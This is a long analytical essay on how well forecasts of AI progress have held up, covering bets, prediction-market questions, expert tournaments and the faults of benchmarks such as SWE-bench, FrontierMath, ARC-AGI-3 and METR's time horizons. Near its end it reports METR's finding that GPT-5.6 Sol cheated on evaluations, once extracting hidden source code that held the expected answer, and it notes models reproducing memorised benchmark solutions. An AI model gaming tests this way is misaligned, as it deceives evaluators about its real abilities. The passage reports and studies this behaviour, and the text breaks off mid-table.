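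Readers objected, and staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI examined the images independently. They accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. The scores show how much depended on the judge:

| Date | Model | Judge | Descriptions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
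| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong reader | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The two verdicts from December 2024 probably concern the same pictures. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* failed only the raven, while Alexander also failed the fox for its missing lipstick. Forecasters also had trouble predicting a strict judge. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's Edwin Chen, but resolved no. Chen says in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the basketball's colour was one difficulty, since most of the balls looked more orange than red.

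Each image had to meet a strict standard, but the model had ten attempts per description and needed to pass only three of the five descriptions. A model that gets only 20% of its images right has an 89% chance of passing any one description and about a 99% chance of passing at least three. Even at 7% per image, it wins slightly more often than not. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, getting all five right on its first try.

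### Marcus's reply to Alexander

Marcus wasn't a party to the bet, but he had a stake in this argument. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he said that his claim that AI had hit a wall was above all about compositionality, the ability to build and understand a whole from its parts.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but denied that this showed mastery of compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row, and he found other failures within minutes.

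Alexander's own account supports part of this. GPT-4o made mistakes when he combined the fox, the raven, the key, the basketball and a newspaper headline in one request. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He considers it a difference of degree but admits he can't prove it.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the five descriptions, and the improvement extended beyond them. Marcus found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 on a new request about a scientist in a nightclub with a frisbee and a basketball. But he is right about the flaw in the bet's design, which Alexander and Vitor could have avoided by having the judge write new descriptions of similar complexity on the day of the test.

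Marcus ended with his own prediction that such counterexamples will "still be easy to find at the end of 2027". The prediction has a date but needs a definition of "easy". One definition would give a named tester an hour with the best public model and count the prediction as correct if the tester finds five descriptions, each at most forty words long, that the model gets wrong four times in a row.

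### Chollet's 80%

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test called ARC to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Chollet helped launch a prize of $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%, about the average human score. He argued that larger language models gain skills by memorising more patterns, and that this doesn't make them more intelligent.

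In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI. Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on material that explicitly tried to anticipate the test. He doubted that a language model would reach that score within a year. More generally, he said he would change his mind after seeing a "critical mass" of cases in which models adapted to truly new tasks.

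Six months later, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within a compute budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet hadn't specified a budget, so the higher score passes his threshold. His condition about training is harder to apply, because OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which had the same format as the test puzzles but weren't the same ones.

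He took the result seriously despite that condition. Willison (2024) quotes him calling it surprising and important, and saying that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. He also said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way never seen before in that family of models, which suggests that he saw it as a new kind of system more than as evidence that scaling works.

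By January 2025 he was stressing how little the test demanded. In another passage that Willison quotes, he says that passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but "rather little" about how intelligent a system is or how close it is to a human. He had already said in the June interview that a solution wouldn't necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone, and had announced plans for a new version of ARC to fix flaws such as overlapping puzzles. But his emphasis did change, from "quite possibly" on track to "rather little" about the distance left, and critics could call that moving the goalposts. A system can be on track without being close, and he had not quantified either.

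Two smaller claims from the same interview are easier to check. Chollet said there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024, which can be checked against official employment figures once someone specifies the country and job category. He also said language models could decode a Caesar cipher with a common shift, such as three or five, but would fail with a shift of nine. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so anyone can test a model on all 25 possible shifts in an afternoon.

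### LeCun's table

In early 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because nobody bothers to write that down. He said that predicting missing words had worked for text, but similar methods had failed on video, from which he thought machines would have to learn how the world works.

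The example has no threshold, and like Alexander's five descriptions it became public, so a correct answer to that one question is poor evidence. The reasoning behind it gives a better prediction. If text lacks the information, a text-only model should do badly on hundreds of new questions about tilted trays, pulled tablecloths and boxes in braking lorries, and a high score would refute him. A model that had also learned from pictures or video wouldn't count. The leading developers now train on images as well, so they have little reason to build the text-only model this test needs.

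## Forecasting questions, markets and expert panels

LeCun was arguing about what text leaves out, so he didn't need a number, but forecasting sites start with one. Somebody writes a question with a threshold and a date, dozens or hundreds of people state probabilities, and a moderator later decides what happened. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect probabilities directly, Manifold lets people trade in play money, and research groups survey panels of experts. These records show how accurate groups have been about scaling and how easily a clear threshold can test the wrong thing.

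### A hundred trillion parameters

In February 2020, three months before OpenAI announced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Matthew Barnett asked on Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020). He chose a threshold close to common estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain. The 203 forecasters gave a 90% chance of yes, and Metaculus resolved the question yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years early. Their Brier score was 0.01, which on paper is a very good result for the optimists.

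The verdict reportedly rested on BaGuaLu's model, a mixture-of-experts design with 174 trillion parameters. *BaGuaLu* (2022), presented at a computing conference eight days after the question resolved, describes how to train "brain scale models" on an entire Chinese supercomputer, the New Generation Sunway. The researchers reported the system's speed on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and claimed only the capability to train one with 174 trillion. This establishes that the machine could hold the larger model and run training steps on it. Nobody appears to have trained that model to a useful state, so the result is not evidence that a network of this size is better than a small one.

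Metaculus later opened a narrower question with the same deadline, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023). One reading of the page showed a 28% chance from 35 forecasters, and another showed 15%. The answer should be no, because the largest publicly known dense model, Tele-FLM-1T, has about a hundredth of the required parameters. However, a company could have kept a larger one secret.

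At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2 quadrillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The token count is more than six times Epoch AI's estimate of usable public text, and the compute is six times that of the largest training run Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. A demonstration that ran only a few training steps would need far less compute. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors could hold the model and run those steps. The word "dense" closes the loophole that BaGuaLu used but would still allow such a demonstration. Requiring the model to reach a lower loss than a named smaller model would close both loopholes.

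Manifold ran its own version, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. One commenter put the public record at 10 trillion, apparently unaware of BaGuaLu or unwilling to count it. Another asked whether joining 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into one mixture-of-experts model would qualify, and was told it would if the total reached 100 trillion. At 70 billion parameters each, 1,400 copies come to 98 trillion, so the model would need 1,429. In mid-2025 traders gave this market a 20% chance, more than three years after Metaculus had declared the same threshold met.

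The confusion also affects forecasts that are still open. Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) covers the record before 2030, and its 51 forecasters had a central estimate of about 1,010 trillion parameters and a range of 190 trillion to 7,010 trillion. If BaGuaLu counts, the bottom of that range is only 9% above a size that researchers claimed in 2022. If only usefully trained models count, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are near the record, the central estimate implies about 360-fold growth. Readers can't tell which kind of model the forecasters had in mind.

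### Will the learning curve slow down?

A Metaculus question from May 2021 is much closer to what people mean when they argue about scaling. In *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models trained* (2021), 29 forecasters gave a 30% chance that, if a model with 10¹⁴ parameters is trained on 10¹⁴ "elapsed tokens of similar-quality data", its learning curve will "have slowed down substantially". A learning curve plots a model's loss during training against the number of tokens processed. The question can stay open until 2050.

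The wording identifies the baseline only as "this graph". A judge in 2050 needs the curve itself, preferably as a table of numbers, because links break. The judge also needs a definition of "substantially", because the answer could depend on it. Suppose that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues holds exactly for a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, and that it can be treated as a learning curve, which is only roughly right. Going from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ tokens then cuts the total loss by 13%, from 2.35 to 2.04, while going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ cuts it by only 2.5%, from 1.79 to 1.75. That is a dramatic slowdown. But if the irreducible loss is subtracted first, the remaining loss falls by 47% in the first step and 44% in the second, which is almost no slowdown.

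The condition may also never come true. Training this model would take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from the largest run known in mid-2025, it would reach that level around the end of 2028. But under the 20-to-1 rule, that much compute should go to a model with 22 trillion parameters, trained on 450 trillion tokens. A developer who built the model in the question would be using one token per parameter and wasting much of the money. If nobody does so by 2050, the question presumably becomes void and the 29 people's forecasts can't be scored.

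### A small model with a large library

The Manifold question *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence* resolves yes if, before 2027, a neural network with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores above 75% on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 95% on MATH. Traders gave this a 25% chance in July 2025, and a version with a 2030 deadline stood at 72%. They apparently expected small models to reach these scores, but not before 2027.

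The thresholds are clear and demanding. At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified by a model of any size was 80.9%. The rules disqualify a model that has obviously memorised the answers, forbid internet access and contact with other AI systems, and allow one minute per question. One minute is very little time to fix a bug in a large program, so a miss could be due to slow processors as much as to small networks.

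A pass would refute the claim that abilities at this level need tens of billions of parameters, but it wouldn't answer the question in the title. A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla, a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The rules also let the model look things up in a fixed database of any size, so some of what a large network stores in its parameters could be stored there instead. And they don't limit training on text written by a much larger model. If a good small model can only be made with the help of a huge one, size is still necessary to produce it. A stricter market would cap the training compute, including the compute used to train any model whose output served as training text.

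### A run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Compute is harder to inflate with a stunt, because somebody has to pay for the operations, but it is also harder for outsiders to measure. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will use at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. It has separate answers for American and other developers, and both can be yes. The rules give priority to a developer's own statement, then to Epoch AI's estimate. If there is no statement and Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, RAND's staff will consult experts or other research organisations.

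The rules cover most foreseeable disputes. The model can be in any domain, but it must be published on or before 31 May 2027, so a model that a company trains and keeps to itself doesn't count. If an estimate arrives late, the judges backdate the result to the model's publication date and ignore forecasts made after that date. The question is void if a model published before it opened turns out to have already passed the threshold.

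They also ignore the confidence ratings that Epoch AI attaches to its estimates, so an estimate marked "speculative" counts the same as one marked "confident". This makes the question easy to resolve but the resolution a little less likely to be correct. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁷ resolves the question yes despite a 40% chance that the real figure is below the threshold.

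On 17 December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus probability of 81% that an American developer would pass the question's compute threshold by the deadline, and 55% that a developer elsewhere would. By 27 January 2026, the figures on the initiative's site were 86% and 56%. The high forecast for an American developer is easy to understand. When the question opened, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, it will double in six months and pass 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the deadline. A yes would therefore add little information, but a no would be strong evidence that spending on single runs had slowed or that developers had stopped publishing what they train. Neither answer would show whether the extra compute makes the models better.

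The fallback to other experts is valuable because a question's designated judge may become unable to resolve it. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) had a lower threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025, but required a finding by the government. Its 31 forecasters put the probability at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question. Metaculus probably did so because President Trump had revoked, in January 2025, the order requiring developers to report such runs. Epoch AI estimates that models did pass 10²⁶ FLOP in time, so the forecasters were probably right about compute, but they received no score because the question was annulled.

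### The Metaculus tournament

Single questions are little evidence of a group's accuracy. The best early evidence comes from a tournament on AI progress, with prize money, that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023.

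Prieto tested for bias by finding the percentile at which the true value fell in each final forecast, which was a full distribution of possible values. If forecasters lean neither way, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they are too cautious about progress, the percentiles cluster near the top. Prieto reversed the scale for quantities such as error rates, where a lower value means faster progress. He found no evidence of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain the difference.

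The result for compute may have limited relevance to scaling, because the questions concerned the price of processors and the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Those machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors. Prieto himself doubted their relevance. On a question about machines that do train AI, forecasters erred in the opposite direction and guessed too low. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* had a median forecast of 27,900 processors for the end of 2023, with the middle half of the forecast between 23,700 and 33,600, but the actual figure was 50,900.

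Accuracy in the tournament was poor. On a logarithmic scale where a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range scores zero, the average forecast scored 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Accuracy didn't improve with more forecasters, at least within the range of 25 to 100 per question, or decline with a longer wait between the last forecast and the outcome.

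Prieto also found that forecasts which overestimated progress tended to do so by a wide margin. For a well-calibrated forecaster, four true values should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles for each one below the 10th. In this tournament, more of them fell below the 10th. The ranges were therefore much too narrow on the low side, and correcting only the average error would have left most of the problem.

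He warned that nobody had thoroughly checked his results, and that most of the questions had closed before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts on a smaller set of earlier questions, for which Metaculus had picked strong forecasters and AI safety specialists, scored 1.77, but only 11 of those questions were numerical.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters (people with proven records on earlier questions) and 89 experts argue in teams and forecast many events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* counts 38 resolved questions out of 172. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons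 to renewable energy.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that models reached by mid-2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given 2% and experts 9%. The experts were closer on all four questions, although the two groups tied overall.

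The tournament's forecasts of training cost soon proved too low. Hadshar and the institute report median forecasts for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Llama 3.1, trained in 2024, used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $170 million at the 2020 price that Finnveden used, or $85 million if the price of computing had halved. Hadshar also notes that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts look better than the tournament's when compared with Epoch AI's estimates, although the tournament's forecasters had two more years of evidence and were forecasting less far ahead.

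Their written reasons help explain the error. Some teams observed that the cost of the largest runs had been stuck around $10 million for years. Others rejected OpenAI's old compute trend, as Lohn and Musser had, because it led to absurd sums of up to $200 billion by 2024. One team reasoned from Hoffmann's results that text was too scarce to train models much above 100 billion parameters, so developers would use smaller models and less compute. It expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, but by outside estimates its training took more than 30 times Chinchilla's compute. The team had good evidence that the old training recipe was inefficient, but wrongly inferred that developers would stop spending.

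A two-year error of this kind matters because people feed such forecasts into long-range models. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run will grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91% in its model of when AI will transform the economy. The model's median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters', and spending accounted for most of the difference. Yet if the cost of the largest run started at $60 million and grew by 19.5% a year, the top of the experts' range, it would reach only $175 million in 2030, while Grok 4 already cost about $2 billion at Finnveden's price.

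Another question in the tournament was how much less compute developers would need to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Forecasters had to predict a number in a table that OpenAI rarely updated. One team noticed that nobody was submitting new entries. Another gave a low forecast that assumed long periods without any recorded change. This approach made sense for forecasting the table but was poorly suited to forecasting efficiency itself.

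### A one-year survey and a standing panel

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025 were a very different group. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Besides the three benchmarks discussed earlier, Epoch AI reports their median forecasts for the following:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
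|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters started from a revenue figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

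Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, and the weapons forecast accounts for more than 60% of the total.

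Respondents to the survey discussed in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* had predicted benchmark results well, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The survey doesn't show that their accuracy on benchmarks makes those dates trustworthy. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did very slightly better on the questions than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Some forecasters expect benchmark scores to rise fast but human-level AI to arrive late, because they think the scores mean little, so a year of benchmark results can't distinguish them from the rest.

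The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which included forecasts of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. In May, when the panel was still answering or had just finished, METR's record was 3 hours 6 minutes.

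Those medians will be right only if the record grows by just 10% to 13% in almost eight months, a rate that would double it every four or five years. From 2019 to 2025, METR's measurements doubled about every seven months. At that pace the record would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and at the four-month pace of more recent estimates it would reach about 12 hours. The forecast isn't wrong yet, and METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons well. But many panelists must have answered without knowing the latest result. When surveying a panel takes weeks, some of its forecasts will have nearly come true by the time they are published.

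### Which way the errors lean

Most of these groups underestimated benchmark scores and the money and hardware behind AI. Forecasters guessed too high on supercomputer rankings, counts of research papers and public worry, which AI companies were not directly trying to improve.

The lean toward low forecasts is real but smaller than the number of misses suggests. Almost all the low forecasts concern the same few years and the same few companies, so by the rule for correlated questions they amount to perhaps a handful of independent observations. Correcting for the lean would also have done little for the 2025 survey, whose median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages missed by 10.1 points on average. Adding 10 points to every forecast would have reduced that only to 9.8, because larger errors on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified would have nearly offset the smaller errors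 on Cybench and OSWorld. Raising every forecast would have helped the superforecasters of 2022 far more, because they believed that a trend was ending, whereas the 2025 respondents had mostly extrapolated one.

### AI 2027's grades for itself

By contrast, *AI 2027*, a prominent scenario forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research and become far more capable than people by around the end of 2027. The project has since graded the forecast by measuring actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. It gave 2025 a grade of about 65%. Later grades were higher, at first nearer 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 70% to 90%.

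The AI 2027 team deserves credit for publicly scoring its own forecast below 100%. But progress as a percentage of the predicted pace is hard to interpret. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%. Measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024, models made 21% of the predicted gain. Measured from the 55% record just before o3, they made 65% of it. A third method compares dates. The scenario allowed about three months from publication to reach 85%, and after nine months the best score was 80.9%, so the pace was less than a third of the one predicted. All three methods are defensible, so the overall score depends on which one the team chooses for each quantity and how it weights the quantities.

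An average also hides changes in speed over time. If both the 65% and the latest range are averages since publication, the world covered about 6 months of the scenario in the last 9 months of 2025, and 11 to 14 months of it in the 16 months to August 2026. It must then have moved at 76% to 122% of the scenario's speed in the last seven of those months. An average of "about 80%" could therefore describe a world that has been consistently slower than the scenario or one that started slowly and has since matched its speed.

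In the scenario, progress becomes extremely fast only after AI systems do most of the research, and the grades so far cover the months before that. Someone who expects AI research to stall in 2027 could agree with every grade to date, so even good grades leave the likelihood ratio between that view and the scenario close to one. Dividing the scenario's 33 months by the latest grade puts its climax between the spring of 2028 and early 2029, but this assumes that the later part of the story will run at the same relative speed as the early part.

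The authors' own probabilities are more useful for this purpose. In a spring 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The project defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No company will ever face that choice, so a judge would have to estimate the answer. A median date can still turn out to be wrong, whereas a percentage of pace can't unless the authors specify in advance what grade would count against the scenario, such as one below 50% at the end of 2026.

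## When the test, the model or the claim changes before the due date

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, one of its most precise forecasts. By February 2026 it was doubtful whether a model could fairly reach that score, because the benchmark's tests rejected correct answers. A forecaster can specify a number, a date and a judge and still run into this kind of problem. The forecaster can't foresee the particular fault, but can write down in advance what happens if one appears.

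### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes with tests hidden from the model, and its repair must pass all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One problem's tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Another problem's description covered only one of three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but its tests checked all three.

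If no model could pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. But a model can pass them unfairly if it saw the published solutions in training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Memorised solutions may also explain how the models in Epoch AI's runs had together solved 87% of the problems.

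These errors move the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model passes 405 of the 500 problems, or 81%. If it failed all 82 flawed problems, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31 of the flawed ones from memory, it solved 89% of the other 418. Both figures are above 85%, although the published score isn't. Both may be too high, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, and some of the 362 it left out may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

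OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that one too, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Investigators working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 were sound by the first count, or 482 by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the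 projects' histories.

This clause would have kept a forecast on either benchmark scorable, or ended it cleanly:

> The judge uses the version of the benchmark available today and keeps every answer. If an audit of both passed and failed tasks finds faults before the deadline, the judge removes the faulty tasks and recalculates the score. The threshold stays the same. If the judge removes more than a fifth of the tasks, the prediction is void.

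A mathematics benchmark has had the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% were affected. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement. Predicting which model would lead was therefore safer than predicting its score.

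The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey was 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but both figures are for the uncorrected version. The same model would probably have scored higher on the corrected problems, making the forecast too low. Since Epoch AI still publishes the old version, a forecast that names it can be scored as written. The commitment should also require the judge to report the corrected score, which is better evidence of mathematical ability.

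### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two sets of scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists them by harness and by how much reasoning the tester asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
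|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations. Its runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. Anyone who had predicted "at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3" could now claim either a pass or a miss, depending on which harness they cited.

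OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers these settings more realistic because its products already use them. ARC Prize answers that its Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that a future AGI should be able to work with it.

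Both arguments are sound, since one harness is better for comparing companies and the other for estimating what a customer will get. It is an error, though, to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison of this kind, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Scores on that harness still rose eightfold between two models released months apart.

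A prediction of "human level" would have been just as unclear. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because using too many actions to solve a game lowers the score.

A forecaster could have prevented the dispute by writing "in the Standard harness as published today, on the semi-private games, at any reasoning setting, for at most $50,000". An optimist who thinks that harness is unfair can write "in any harness" instead and keep the same cost limit. Chollet's 80% for the first ARC test also had no cost limit.

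### A time horizon beyond the longest task

METR calculates its time horizons from about 230 tasks, mostly in software. It measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task and has the model attempt each one several times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task of length t:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which are tidier than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as how long a model can work alone.

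Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve gives the model a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 50% chance. To distinguish the two models, METR would need many 40-hour tasks, but its suite has none longer than 30 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

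Near the limit of a test, small choices can change the result a great deal. When METR (2026) counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This hypothetical record is better than the real one, but without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

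METR also found a mistake in its program, which had penalised steep curves and so inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction of 3 March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%. A model recorded at 15 hours could have dropped to 12 with no change in its answers, so it would have met a 14-hour threshold in February and missed it in March. A commitment can avoid this by specifying the value shown on METR's page on the due date and ignoring later corrections.

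Forecasters who say that METR's trend will continue also need to specify a doubling time for their prediction to be testable. METR's original estimate was about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of tasks, and its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Counting only models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days. METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes 1.7 doublings, which is five months at the fastest of these rates and a year at the slowest.

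Even a fixed rate may not describe steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust trends that include older models, whose horizons lay in the 2-to-30-minute range, but it matters less for the trend among recent models.

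GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range | At least 40 hours? |
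|---|---|---|---|
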